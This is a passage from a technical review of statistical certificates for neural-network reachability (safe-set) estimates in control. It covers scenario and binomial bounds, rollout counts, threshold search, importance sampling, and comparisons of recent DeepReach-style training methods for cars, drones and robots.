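Calafiore, in his 2026 paper on the same connection, adds discarded scenarios to the first direction. He extends the symmetry argument for the smallest circle around the parcels. If a new scenario that violates the solution had been in the sample from the start, it would have been either one of the $r$ discarded scenarios or one of those that determine the solution. If at most $\zeta$ retained scenarios determine the solution, then

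$$\mathbb{E}[W]\le\frac{r+\zeta}{N+1},$$

where $W$ is the violation probability of the solution.

The argument requires that removing any other retained scenario leaves the solution unchanged, and Calafiore warns that not every way of discarding satisfies this. A small example shows how it can fail. Four parcels land along a road, at 0, 4, 5 and 9.5 metres, and the operator wants the shortest stretch that contains all but one. That stretch runs from 0 to 5. The parcel at 4 metres is inside it and seems irrelevant, but without that parcel the shortest stretch would run from 5 to 9.5. So the parcel at 4 metres also helps to determine the solution, which raises $\zeta$ and weakens the bound. (The example comes from no paper.)

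Calafiore states that his main result bounds an average, and that he derives no new exact law for how $W$ varies between samples when a program has several variables and discarded constraints. He describes the result's value as interpretive, since classical scenario theory already gives the same numbers. He also says he offers no general guarantee that holds conditionally on the number of determining scenarios the engineer observes, and cites a 2023 paper by Garatti and Campi showing that no such guarantee is possible without further information.

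The Clopper-Pearson bound has the same limitation. Its confidence level applies to all the batches an engineer might have drawn, not only to those with the failure count she observed. In the two-rollout example with $p = 0.95$, the bound is true for 90% of batches overall but false for every batch with one failure.

For a single threshold, Calafiore does give the exact law, with $r$ fixed in advance. He also shows how to combine several such certificates. Suppose each requirement has a bound on its violation probability and a risk that the bound is false. Then the probability of violating at least one requirement is at most the sum of the bounds, and the risk that this combined bound is false is at most the sum of the risks. The requirements need not be independent. For a rocket that must stay above a minimum altitude and avoid an obstacle, an engineer could certify the two conditions separately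 and allow more failures for one than for the other.

Calafiore tried this on a model that predicts a system's output four steps ahead. He calibrated a margin for each step on 120 examples and divided a 22% total allowed probability of violation among the steps. The prediction missed the true trajectory about 6% of the time on average, so the combined bound was conservative. The division still affected how a simple controller performed. When he allowed more errors at the later steps, the controller applied an average input of 0.35 and broke the output limit 1.7% of the time. When he allowed more at the earlier steps, the average input fell to 0.24 and the violations to 0.25%.

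### One batch to choose and certify a threshold

Coppola and Mazo leave open whether some other formulation of conformal prediction could bound a failure probability. One can, and it does something that the Clopper-Pearson bound cannot do alone: it certifies a threshold chosen from the same rollouts. (The derivation is a calculation made here. It relies only on the law for a single threshold.)

The engineer fixes $r$, draws $N$ starting states from the whole state space, and runs one rollout from each. She gives each state the score

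$$s(x)=\begin{cases}\tilde V(x,0) & \text{if } J(x)\le0,\\ -\infty & \text{if } J(x)>0.\end{cases}$$

A failing state's score is its learned value, and a successful state's score is lower than that of any failing state. She sets the threshold $\delta$ to the $(r+1)$-th largest score, defines $S$ as the set of states whose learned value exceeds $\delta$, and declares $S$ safe. If $r$ or fewer rollouts fail, $\delta$ is $-\infty$ and $S$ is the whole state space.

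A new state scores above $\delta$ only if its rollout fails and its learned value is above $\delta$. Falling outside the predicted set therefore means being in $S$ and failing, which is the event that the engineer wants to be rare. The single-threshold law gives

$$\Pr\big\{\Pr(x\in S\text{ and }J(x)\le0)>\varepsilon\big\}\le B_N(r,\varepsilon).$$

The outer probability is over the batch, and the inner one is over a new state. Many scores tie at $-\infty$, but ties can only make the bound more conservative. This formulation answers both of Coppola and Mazo's objections, because the engineer fixes $r$ before sampling and the theorem bounds the probability of drawing an unsafe state in the declared safe set.

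The result is a joint probability, for a state drawn from the whole state space. The violation rate in a certificate is conditional, because it refers to states drawn from $S$. To convert one into the other, the engineer divides by the probability of $S$:

$$\Pr(J(x)\le0\mid x\in S)=\frac{\Pr(x\in S\text{ and }J(x)\le0)}{\Pr(x\in S)}\le\frac{\varepsilon}{v},$$

where $v$ is a lower bound on $\Pr(x\in S)$. She can get $v$ from a second sample of states by counting how many have learned values above the threshold. This needs no simulation, only evaluations of the network, so the sample can be very large. The risk that $v$ is wrong adds to β.

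A low joint bound can still allow a high failure rate inside $S$ when $S$ is small. With 10,000 rollouts, $r=10$ and β = 0.05, the joint bound is 0.17%, so out of every 1,000 states drawn from the whole space, at most 1.7 on average will be in $S$ and fail. If $S$ fills half the space, the failure rate inside it is at most 0.34%. If $S$ fills only 2%, about 20 of the 1,000 states are in $S$, so the failure rate could be as high as 8.5%.

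The engineer can reduce this loss by sampling only from the states that the network already classes as safe and raising the threshold from there. The bound is then divided by the fraction of that smaller region that she keeps. Lin and Bansal's loop kept 74% of it in the 2022 experiment with three cars, and dividing by 0.74 would multiply the bound by only 1.35.

The first round of that loop is this method with $r=0$, since it raises the threshold to the highest learned value of any failed rollout. With 75,683 rollouts and β = $10^{-16}$, the joint bound after one round is $4.9\times10^{-4}$. If the remaining set fills at least half of the state space, that round alone supports a violation rate below the target of one in a thousand, apart from the small added risk in estimating $v$, so the later rounds would be unnecessary.

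A larger $r$ also protects the set from isolated failures. In the earlier region, where one rollout in 2,000 fails at every learned value, a batch of 75,683 has about 38 failures. With $r=0$ and β = 0.05, the engineer keeps on average 1/39 of the region, and the bound on the violation rate for a set of that size is 1.5 in a thousand. With $r=60$, she almost certainly keeps the whole region, and the bound is slightly below one in a thousand (an illustrative calculation). But she must choose $r$ before she runs the rollouts, or divide β among the values of $r$ she is willing to use, because here the set changes with $r$.

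## How many rollouts a certificate needs

Simulation time limits how strong a certificate an engineer can get. For a fixed candidate safe set $S$ and no failures in $N$ rollouts, the binomial test requires $(1-\varepsilon)^N\le\beta$, so

$$N\;\ge\;\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{-\ln(1-\varepsilon)}\;\approx\;\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The table lists the smallest whole number that satisfies the exact inequality (a calculation made here).

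| Certified rate ε | β = 0.05 | β = $10^{-3}$ | β = $10^{-6}$ | β = $10^{-16}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 299 | 688 | 1,375 | 3,666 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 2,995 | 6,905 | 13,809 | 36,823 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 29,956 | 69,075 | 138,149 | 368,396 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 299,572 | 690,773 | 1,381,545 | 3,684,118 |

Lin and Bansal's one-line condition includes a factor of 2, which made their batches of 75,683 about twice as large as the table requires. Alamo and colleagues had already reduced that factor to about 1.58 in 2013, and another of their formulas removes it when the test has no failures.

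Moving right along a row takes relatively few extra rollouts, because each failure-free rollout multiplies the chance that a bad set has survived so far by at most $1-\varepsilon$. At ε = $10^{-3}$, about 2,300 more rollouts make β ten times smaller, however small it already is. Moving down a column takes many more, because a set that fails once in 10,000 starts needs 10,000 rollouts on average to produce its first failure, about ten times as many as a set that fails once in 1,000.

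A better analysis of the same rollouts cannot reduce these numbers. Any rule that always accepts a set with zero violation rate must accept whenever all $N$ rollouts succeed, and a set with a violation rate just above ε passes all $N$ with probability close to $(1-\varepsilon)^N$.

### What depends on the dimension

The number of state variables does not appear in the formula. The proof uses only whether each rollout succeeds, so a nine-dimensional state gives the same yes-or-no result as a three-dimensional one. Lin and Bansal used the same batch size for one car, the six-dimensional rocket and the three cars. (A guarantee for every state is a different problem, in which the dimension does matter.)

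The dimension can still affect how much computation each rollout takes. At every time step, the simulator evaluates the network's gradient and advances the dynamics. With 100 steps per rollout, 36,823 rollouts take about 3.7 million gradient evaluations. Doubling the horizon or halving the time step doubles that number.

Rejection sampling needs more draws when $S$ is small. If $S$ fills a fraction $v$ of the state space, the engineer draws $1/v$ states on average for each one she keeps. For the rocket with no-go zones, where the certified volume was 0.19, that is about five draws. A rejected draw takes only one evaluation of the network, so rejections add little computation compared with the rollouts. But $S$ can become a very small part of a high-dimensional space. For illustration, if $S$ covered 90% of the range of each variable independently, it would fill 39% of a nine-dimensional box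 and 0.5% of a fifty-dimensional one.

The quality of the network matters more than either cost, since no number of rollouts can make up for a violation rate above ε.

### The chance that a good set passes

β limits the chance of certifying a bad set. It says nothing about how often a good set gets its certificate. For a zero-failure test of a set with violation rate $p$, that chance is

$$(1-p)^N\approx e^{-pN}\approx\beta^{\,p/\varepsilon}.$$

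Suppose the target is $10^{-4}$, β is $10^{-16}$, and the true rate is half the target. The 368,396 rollouts then contain about 18 failures on average, and the chance that they contain none is $10^{-8}$. To pass nine times out of ten, the set would need a violation rate about 350 times lower than the one the engineer wants to certify. With β = 0.05, it would need to be only 28 times lower. A tiny β is therefore less of a bargain than the table suggests, because it also makes the test much harder for a good set to pass. (The calculations in this part are made here unless a source is named.)

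In Lin and Bansal's tests, the undertrained car's final set had 3 failures in a million fresh rollouts, so another batch of 75,683 would pass about 80% of the time. The sets for the three cars and the rocket had 5 in a million and would pass 68% of the time. The fully trained car's set had 32 in a million and would pass only 9% of the time, so the loop's last batch for that car was probably lucky.

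Alamo and colleagues give an example in which the best available design violates its specification 7.4% of the time and the target is 10%, with β = $10^{-4}$. If the test allows no failures and the sample grows each round as they prescribe, the best design has about a 1 in 1,900 chance of passing the first round. Later tests use larger samples and are harder to pass. Even with unlimited rounds, the chance of accepting a design stays below 0.2%.

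The remedy is a larger batch in which some rollouts may fail. Let $\rho=p/\varepsilon$ be the true rate as a fraction of the target, and suppose the engineer allows $\rho N\varepsilon$ failures, which is the number she should expect. Chernoff's inequality, in a sharper form than the one behind the one-line condition, gives the sufficient size

$$N\approx\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{\varepsilon\,(1-\rho+\rho\ln\rho)}.$$

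With a target of $10^{-4}$ and β = $10^{-16}$, a certificate needs 550,000 rollouts if the true rate is a tenth of the target, 2.4 million if it is half, and 71 million if it is nine-tenths. Sets that only just meet the requirement therefore account for most of the rollouts.

The exact binomial sum is slightly more favourable. With 2.2 million rollouts, the test may allow 109 failures, and a set at half the target rate passes about half the time. With 2.4 million it may allow 123, and the chance rises to 63%. A 90% chance takes about 2.9 million. Alamo and colleagues also give a formula that needs no numerical solution. To allow $m$ failures, it is enough that

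$$N\ge\frac1\varepsilon\Big(m+\ln\frac1\beta+\sqrt{2m\ln\frac1\beta}\Big).$$

For 109 failures this gives 2.35 million, about 7% more than the exact sum requires.

### Searching for a threshold

So far the engineer has tested one set. In practice she wants the largest set that passes, so she computes the bound at many thresholds, as Lin and Bansal did for their curve of ε against volume. If she then picks the best point, her choice depends partly on luck in the sampled rollouts.

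Sets at different thresholds share rollouts, so a sample that lets one set pass by chance may let another pass too. Suppose one set makes up half of another, both have violation rates just above the target, and the expected number of failures in the sample is about three for the smaller set and six for the larger. At 95% confidence, the smaller set passes only with no failures, which happens 5.0% of the time. The larger set passes with at most one. In another 0.7% of samples, the larger set passes and the smaller does not, so the chance that at least one set wrongly passes is 5.7%. With $m$ thresholds, this chance can be anything up to $m\beta$.

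One repair is to choose the threshold on one batch and test it on another. The engineer can search the first batch however she likes, then test a single set at the full β. The first batch can be fairly small because a poor choice lowers only the chance of passing. If the chosen set fails, she needs a new batch and has to allocate β across repeated attempts, as in the repaired loop.

She can also divide β equally among $m$ thresholds that she lists before sampling, which changes $\ln(1/\beta)$ to $\ln(m/\beta)$ in a zero-failure test. At β = $10^{-16}$, using a hundred thresholds increases the number of rollouts by 12.5%, and using a million increases it by 37.5%. At β = 0.05, using a hundred thresholds multiplies the number by about 2.5.

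Testing in a fixed order avoids the division. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes this method for tuning trained models so that their error rate stays below a limit. In one example, a classifier answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, and the paper bounds the error rate among those answers. This rate corresponds exactly to the violation rate among states whose learned value exceeds a threshold. The binomial test for each threshold uses only the examples above it.

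For a reachable set, the engineer would start at a high threshold, where she expects few failures, and test the set above it at the full β. If it passes, she moves to the next lower threshold, and she continues until a set fails. She then keeps the last set that passed. She needs no correction for running several tests, because she can certify a set whose violation rate exceeds ε only if the first such set in her order passes. She doesn't know which set that is, but it doesn't depend on the sample, so the chance that it passes is at most β.

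The argument holds even if the violation rate does not rise steadily as the threshold falls. *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) uses it to control error rates that may likewise go up and down with the setting. The argument does require the engineer to choose the order without looking at the rollouts.

A bad testing order can leave the engineer with no certified set. If a few failing states have very high learned values, the first small set may fail even though larger sets would have passed. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore allow several starting points and divide β among them instead of among all the thresholds. The first set also needs enough rollouts. At ε = $10^{-4}$ and β = $10^{-16}$, a batch of a million rollouts is useful only if at least 368,396 of its starting states lie above the first threshold.

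Angelopoulos and colleagues also tried a single bound that holds for all thresholds at once, but it performed poorly. In their experiments, testing the thresholds in order did much better than dividing the allowed risk equally among them. That advantage shrinks at the tiny values of β common in work on reachable sets. There, dividing the risk equally requires so few extra rollouts that its simplicity probably makes it the better choice.

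### Looking for rare failures

Plain sampling spends nearly all its rollouts on successes. Importance sampling draws more of the starting states from places where failures seem likely and corrects for the excess. If $\mu$ is the density of the certification distribution and $q$ the density actually used for sampling, a failure at $x$ counts as

$$w(x)=\frac{\mu(x)}{q(x)}$$

instead of 1. If the engineer samples some region ten times as often as the certification distribution would, each failure there counts as a tenth. The average over all rollouts, with successes counted as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the violation rate.

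Importance sampling could greatly reduce the number of rollouts needed to estimate a small failure probability $p$. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) explains that plain sampling needs a number of rollouts proportional to $1/p$ to reach a given relative accuracy. A well-designed importance sampler needs a number that grows only as a power of $\ln(1/p)$. The ideal sampler would draw only failing states, but building it requires already knowing where they are. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) notes that practical versions must first find many failures to learn from.

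A sampler that misses a group of failures can give a badly wrong estimate without warning. Arief and colleagues prove this for a standard normal variable that fails above $\gamma$ or below $-k\gamma$, when the engineer knows only about the upper region and centres her sampling there. With $\gamma=4$ and $k=0.9$, the true failure probability is $1.9\times10^{-4}$. Her estimate settles near $3.2\times10^{-5}$, about a sixth of the true value, and the scatter among her samples is misleadingly small. A sample lands in the lower region about once in $10^{14}$ draws (an illustrative calculation), and the estimator is unbiased only because those rare samples carry enormous weights.

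Arief and colleagues avoid the problem by training a classifier whose predicted failure region contains the entire true failure region, then estimating the probability of the predicted region. Their guarantee assumes that any state more extreme in every coordinate than a failing state also fails. This assumption does not hold for the Dubins car in its usual coordinates, because turning further can take the car from a heading that hits the disc to one that misses it.

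Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, make a weaker assumption. They draw a share $a$ of the starting states from a suspected failure region and the rest from the certification distribution, so no weight can exceed $1/(1-a)$. With probability at least $1-\beta$, the violation rate is then at most

$$\bar Z+\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\beta)}{N}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\cdot\frac{1}{1-a},$$

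where $\bar Z$ and $\hat V$ are the mean and variance of the weighted results. (The printed theorem puts the last term under the square root too, but the proof ends with the form given here.) The bound holds even if the suspected region is wrong. It does require the engineer to calculate both densities. For a uniform distribution over $S$ she needs the volume of $S$ relative to the suspected region, which she can usually only estimate.

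The new bound was first tested on a simulated car that must brake behind another car. The candidate set assumed braking at 8 metres per second squared, but the simulated car could brake at only 3, so failures occurred in a thin strip near the boundary. The true violation rate was about 0.85%, and the new bound approached it much faster than the binomial bound did as $N$ grew. The gain was modest on a twelve-dimensional quadrotor, where the model of the failure region missed some of the failures. With a million rollouts and β = $10^{-6}$, the new bound was 1.38% and the binomial bound 1.43%, against a true rate of about 1.37%.

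For the much smaller rates in reachability certificates, this bound saves very little. If no rollout fails, its first two terms vanish, and with $a=0.15$ and β = $10^{-16}$ the last term is 2.8 times the ordinary zero-failure bound. Even with perfect knowledge of the failure region, certifying $10^{-4}$ for a set that fails at half that rate would take about 2.1 million rollouts, compared with 2.2 million for an even chance of certifying it with plain sampling (calculations made here). A better inequality could reduce the 2.1 million, but not below $\ln(1/\beta)/\big((1-a)\varepsilon\big)$, or about 433,000 in this case. At least that many rollouts are needed to rule out failures outside the suspected region, because only draws from the certification distribution can reveal them there.

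Other methods search for failures in stages. Multilevel splitting first finds rollouts with small margins, generates new starting states near theirs, and repeats this with smaller margins until some rollouts fail. It can break a failure rate of one in a million into six steps of one in ten. Arief and colleagues point out that its accuracy depends on how well the random steps between states explore each level. The cross-entropy method repeatedly adjusts the sampling distribution towards failures, but it can miss some failures if the family of distributions is too simple.

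*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) instead fits a fast-to-evaluate statistical model to a small number of simulations and does the importance sampling on that model, so the estimate depends on the model's accuracy. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, report that earlier importance samplers do not scale to large state spaces and long horizons. Their sampler adapts to the current state, and it gave more accurate estimates than plain sampling on four systems. An accurate estimate on test problems is weaker than a certificate, which must hold for failure regions nobody anticipated.

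An engineer can safely use any of these searches as long as she runs it before the certification test. As an illustration, suppose a set fails at half the target rate of $10^{-4}$. A search finds most of its failing states, and a slightly higher threshold excludes 99% of those states without shrinking the set much. At β = $10^{-16}$, the chance of passing a zero-failure test with 368,396 fresh rollouts then rises from $10^{-8}$ to 83%. Any failures the search missed are still in $S$, and the fresh rollouts sample them at their true frequency.

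## 2024 to 2026: the certificate in later learning methods

Lin and Bansal designed their certificate to check a finished network. Since 2024, researchers who propose new training methods have also used it to compare their results, because the share of the state space that passes at a given ε can be computed even where no ground truth exists. Other researchers have kept the statistics but changed the score, ranking errors in the learned value, or in the equation behind it, instead of rollout margins.

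### A simulator without equations

Many robot simulators compute the next state for any input but don't provide the dynamics $f$ as a formula. Chilakamarri, Feng and Bansal (2024), in *Reachability Analysis for Black-Box Dynamical Systems*, train DeepReach on such systems. The equation for $V$ requires the largest value of $\nabla V\cdot f(x,u)$ over all inputs. To estimate it, they step the simulator forward by a very short time $\Delta$ with many random inputs, use $(x_{\text{next}}-x)/\Delta$ in place of $f$, and keep the largest resulting value of $\nabla V\cdot f$. One network learns this maximum, and a second learns which input attains it and becomes the controller.

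The certificate needs only rollouts, not the system's equations. Chilakamarri and colleagues run the learned controller in the simulator and require that at most a fraction ε of rollouts fail from states whose learned value is above the threshold δ. They use β = $10^{-10}$ and certify each network at ε = $10^{-2}$ and at $10^{-3}$. They don't report the number of rollouts, but a binomial test would need at least 2,292 and 23,015, respectively (calculated for this report). They measure volume by checking the learned values of another three million states, which takes no simulation.

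They tested two systems, each of which must avoid a disc. One is a car with a six-dimensional state, whose tyres slide if it brakes and steers hard at the same time. The other is a four-legged robot whose value network receives eight numbers, two of which summarize the joints. The table gives the percentage of the state space left outside the certified set, so lower is better.

| Training method | Car, ε = $10^{-2}$ | Car, ε = $10^{-3}$ | Robot, ε = $10^{-2}$ | Robot, ε = $10^{-3}$ |
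|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned maximum | 3.48 | 4.33 | 6.87 | 8.36 |
| Extreme inputs only | 3.91 | 10.30 | 16.96 | 34.01 |
| Value iteration | 5.03 | 7.43 | 14.51 | 34.29 |
| Discounted value iteration | 3.78 | 8.50 | 12.27 | 30.82 |
| Learned dynamics model | 5.56 | 5.56 | 11.03 | 17.50 |

The second method tries only the extreme values of each input, so it doesn't need to train a network for the maximum. The two value-iteration methods come from reinforcement learning. The last method first fits a model of the dynamics, with an allowance for the model's errors.

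### Training guided by simulated control

DeepReach is trained only on violations of the equation, and it sometimes converges to a badly wrong solution. Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, add approximate values of $V$ to the training data. They simulate 100 random variations of a control plan from a random state, keep the one with the largest safety margin, and repeat this ten times. A simulated plan achieves the best margin found, so apart from time-step errors that margin can't exceed $V$. As training extends to longer horizons, they use the partly trained network to help generate new values. A final stage penalizes optimistic errors a hundred times more heavily.

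They then correct the learned value using Lin and Bansal's 2024 procedure. The score is again the rollout margin under the induced controller, with ε = $10^{-3}$ and β = $10^{-16}$. They also don't report the number of rollouts here, but these values require at least 36,823. They measure the certified volume, which they call the recovered volume, using a million uniformly drawn states.

The first test used a drone that moves only vertically between a floor and a ceiling. The drone's true safe set, computed with a grid solver, is 26.22% of the state space. The guided network certified 24.62%, while plain DeepReach and a network trained only on the simulated answers each certified nothing. On a 13-dimensional quadrotor, the three methods certified 93.69%, 71.26% and 42.99%, respectively. On a seven-dimensional model racing car, only the guided network certified anything, with a score of 76.08%.

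Only failed rollouts raise the threshold δ, so a network could underestimate the value of every safe state by a metre and still need no positive threshold. The threshold is therefore not a high-confidence bound on the error of the value function, although Feng and colleagues and Chilakamarri and colleagues both describe it as one. The racing car's threshold of 0.12 shows that failures are rare where the learned value exceeds 0.12, but the learned values could still be off by more than 0.12.

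Both papers rely on the disputed conformal theorem, but the binomial test gives the same numbers for any threshold fixed before the certifying rollouts. The numbers also hold, at a slightly higher risk, if the threshold was chosen using the same $N$ rollouts, provided that only the learned values of sampled states were considered as thresholds. For any one sampled state, the other states are independent of it, so those with higher learned values are a random sample from the set above that threshold. The chance that this set wrongly passes the binomial test is therefore at most $\beta$. With $N$ sampled states, the total risk is at most $N\beta$. For a million rollouts, that is $10^{-4}$ at the first paper's $\beta$ and $10^{-10}$ at the second's (calculated here).

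### When certified volumes can be compared

A method can't raise its certified volume by overestimating the safe set, because if a set $S$ has a violation rate of at most ε, at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of it is safe. The quadrotor's certified 93.69% therefore includes safe states that make up at least 93.6% of the whole space, whatever the true safe set looks like. At the same ε, a larger certified volume guarantees more safe states, so methods can be compared on this measure without ground truth.

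*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) notes that a set with a conformal guarantee need not be close to the full reachable set in Hausdorff distance, roughly the farthest that any point of one set lies from the other. A long, thin region of failures can extend deep into $S$ and add almost nothing to the violation rate.

Certified volume is also a poor guide to average accuracy. For the vertical drone, Feng and colleagues found that a network trained without refreshing the simulated answers had a mean squared error of 0.23, about 25 times that of the full method, but still had a certified volume of 20.04%. The network trained only on simulated answers had an error of 0.41 and a certified volume of zero. Lin and Bansal's rocket with no-go zones showed that zero certified volume doesn't prove the controller is bad.

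Training methods need to be compared at the same ε, because their ranking can change with it. For the sliding car, the learned dynamics model comes last at ε = $10^{-2}$ and second at $10^{-3}$, while discounted value iteration drops from second to fourth. The learned model's certified share is 5.56% at both levels. The threshold may never have been lowered below zero, in which case lowering it might have let the model certify more at ε = $10^{-2}$.

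A fair comparison of value functions also requires the controllers to follow the same rule. In the black-box experiments, one method chose the car's input from a grid of 36 combinations, and another used only the extremes, which for this car can mean braking and steering until it slides. The table therefore compares pairs of a value function and a controller. This is the right comparison for an engineer who will deploy the pair, but it doesn't establish which value function was more accurate. Feng and colleagues used one formula to derive all the controllers in their comparison from the learned values. They applied the final stage of training only to their own method because they found that it made the other two worse. Without that stage, their method still certified 93.18% for the quadrotor and 66.53% for the racing car, well above the other two.

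The sampling region matters because both the volume and the violation rate are measured over it. For example, a candidate set might have two failures per thousand rollouts. If enlarging the state space doubles the set's size by adding states far from any obstacle, the rate falls to one in a thousand and the set can pass at ε = $10^{-3}$ with no improvement in the network. A region with few dangerous states also reduces the differences between methods' scores. The quadrotor's failure set fills only 3.09% of its state space, so no method could score above about 97%.

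Even within one paper, percentages may refer to different regions. Feng and colleagues could not certify a fourth method on the racing car, and they list its volume as 167%. That is possible only if they divided by something smaller than the state space, probably the part of it on the track. In a 40-dimensional test problem where the goal was to reach a target, their 97.14% is a share of the true tube. Comparing these percentages across systems would be meaningless.

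Results also vary between training runs. The racing car's certified volume was 76.3%, 76.0% and 74.2% with three increasingly large sets of simulated answers, so a gap of two points between methods could easily be chance. So could the difference between 3.48% and 3.78% at the top of the car's first column. The gaps for the four-legged robot at $10^{-3}$ are much too large to be chance.

### The gap between learned value and achieved return

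A filter lets a robot follow its ordinary controller until the learned value gives a warning, and then a safety controller takes over. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, use conformal prediction to decide how early to switch. They score a state by how far its learned value exceeds what the safety controller actually achieves from there:

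$$s(x)=\max\{0,\;\tilde V(x)-V^{\text{ach}}(x)\}.$$

Here $V^{\text{ach}}$ is the achieved return, a discounted version of the smallest margin along the simulated trajectory. The conformal threshold $\hat q$ comes from the scores of 10,000 states, each from a different trajectory, at an error rate of $\alpha=0.06$. The filter switches whenever the learned value of the next state is at most $\hat q$. If new states resemble the calibration states, the achieved return is at least $\tilde V-\hat q$ with probability 94%, on average over calibration samples.

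Unlike δ in the two earlier papers, $\hat q$ bounds an error in the learned value, but it doesn't bound the chance of a crash. The 94% applies to one state, while a trip lasts up to 200 steps. Discounting also means that the return can be positive even when the car goes on to crash. In an illustrative calculation with a discount factor of 0.99, where the margin falls by 0.5 at each step and reaches −0.1 at the crash, the achieved return is slightly above zero six steps before the crash. The filter also changes which states the car visits by switching earlier, as Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge.

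They therefore add a second stage that tests the complete system. It draws $N$ starting states from the distribution expected in use, runs the filtered controller from each, and counts the $k$ trajectories that enter the failure set. The learned value function does not restrict the starting states, so the result covers the whole starting distribution, including any starts from which no controller could have kept the car out of the failure set.

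The theorem for this stage gives the probability of a safe trajectory the same Beta distribution as Lin and Bansal's conformal theorem does. Its proof has the same flaw, which the Clopper-Pearson bound again repairs. Tabbara and colleagues plot the Beta curves for several values of $N$ without fixing ε and β.

Their test was a ten-dimensional problem in which a car overtakes another while avoiding an oncoming one. They trained five networks that differed only in their random starting weights and ran each in 50 trials. The ordinary controller alone crashed or left the road in 46% of trials. With the five networks' filters, the rates were 8%, 22%, 2%, 4% and 6%. The network with the 22% rate had the largest correction, $\hat q=2.37$, against 0.87 for the best. Its filter switched so early that the safety controller often had to act in situations it had rarely met in training.

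Another filter combines the five networks. It keeps the ordinary controller as long as at least one network's corrected value is positive, and otherwise hands control to the network with the highest corrected value. Relying on the highest of five bounds is risky in principle, because if each is wrong 6% of the time, at least one could be wrong up to 30% of the time. In the trials, the combined filter failed only 4% of the time when it could change networks at every step, and 6% when it had to stay with one network until the danger passed.

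The best single network failed once in 50 trials and the better combination failed twice, too small a difference to show which is better. At 95% confidence, the Clopper-Pearson upper bounds on their failure rates are 9.1% and 12.1%. But nobody knew beforehand which network would be best, and dividing β among the five networks to allow for that choice raises the best network's bound to 12.6%, slightly above the 12.1% for a combination chosen in advance (calculations made for this report). The ensemble's practical advantage is that an engineer can use it without first finding out which network is bad.

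### Certificates computed during flight

The certificates above take tens of thousands of rollouts and are computed before the robot moves. In *From Global to Local*, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) compute smaller ones while a simulated drone races an opponent through a gate, a 12-dimensional problem. They settle for ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001, with $N=158$, to keep the sampling fast enough.

The method certifies a coarse region first. It simulates 158 pairs of nearby starting states under the same inputs, records how far the two trajectories in each pair drift apart at each time step, and lowers the predicted margins accordingly. The proof applies ε = 0.1 to each step separately, but the trajectory is safe only if the drift stays within its limit at all the relevant steps. Treating the limits for 30 steps as one scenario program with 30 variables gives a valid bound of about 0.29 for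 all 30 steps together (calculated for this report).

When the drone is outside that region, Smith and colleagues place a ball around the nearest point on its boundary. They shrink the ball with Lin and Bansal's 2022 loop, using 158 rollouts per round and adjusting the radius instead of the threshold. They recognize that the theorem covers only the last batch, and they leave a certificate for the whole procedure to future work. Adding up the risk over all rounds gives such a certificate. A ball with a violation rate above 0.1 passes a batch of 158 with probability at most $5.9\times10^{-8}$, so the total risk stays below 0.001 for about 17,000 rounds.

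The drone updates its control every 100 milliseconds, but the full calculation averaged 126 milliseconds on a desktop computer with a fast graphics card. A bound as strict as ε = $10^{-3}$ would need at least 6,905 rollouts per batch at the same β, so for now certification during flight is limited to much weaker bounds.

### Scoring the equation

A rollout tests the system against only one opponent's moves. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) instead scores the learned solution against the equation, which already accounts for the worst opponent. The network is trained to underestimate the value, with the heaviest penalties on violations that could put the learned value $\tilde V$ above the true value $V$. If no such violation exceeded $b$ anywhere, $\tilde V$ could exceed $V$ by at most $bT$, and every state with a learned value above $bT$ would be safe.

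To estimate $b$, Givens and colleagues draw 200,000 random pairs of a state and a time and take the 198,137th smallest violation. With 99.9% confidence, 99% of all pairs then have a violation of at most $b$. Coppola and Mazo's objections don't apply, because the rank is fixed in advance and the claim covers only how often a new pair's violation is at most $b$. But the remaining 1% of pairs may lie on the trajectories from far more than 1% of starting states, so the sample gives no bound on the violation rate. Givens and colleagues say that the shifted tube is not a formal certificate.

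The paper compares training methods by the volume of the shifted tube, where smaller is better. For three cooperating cars, the new network's tube filled 24.7% of the state space and DeepReach's filled 37.9%. For the 13-dimensional quadrotor, the figures were 7.1% and 12.4%. Part of the difference comes from the size of the shift. The new network satisfies a second condition of the equation by construction, but DeepReach can violate it, so DeepReach's threshold is $b(T+1)$. With $T=1$, DeepReach's shift is twice as large for the same $b$.

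Two pursuit problems have exact solutions, which allow a fairer comparison. The shifted tube was 16% smaller than DeepReach's in the three-dimensional problem and 27% smaller in the six-dimensional one. Givens and colleagues then chose each network's threshold so that it missed at most 1% of the truly unsafe states. At that matched error rate, their tube was 2% smaller than DeepReach's in three dimensions and 0.4% larger in six.

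## Safe for most states or safe for every state

Engineers can make two quite different claims about a candidate safe set $S$:

- A state drawn at random from $S$ gives a failed rollout with probability at most ε.
- No state in $S$ gives a failed rollout.

The certificates described so far support only the claim that most states in a set are safe, not that every state is. In their second paper, Lin and Bansal computed a certificate for a three-car set from which 731 rollouts had just failed. With high confidence, most states in that set are safe, but some are not.

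Raising the confidence level does not turn a guarantee for most states into a guarantee for every state. Lowering β from 0.05 to $10^{-16}$ makes it less likely that the bound ε on the violation rate is wrong, but ε stays the same. Claiming a violation rate of exactly zero after $N$ successes would require the condition $(1-\varepsilon)^N\le\beta$ to hold with ε = 0. The left side is then 1 for every $N$, so no number of rollouts gives any confidence in that claim.

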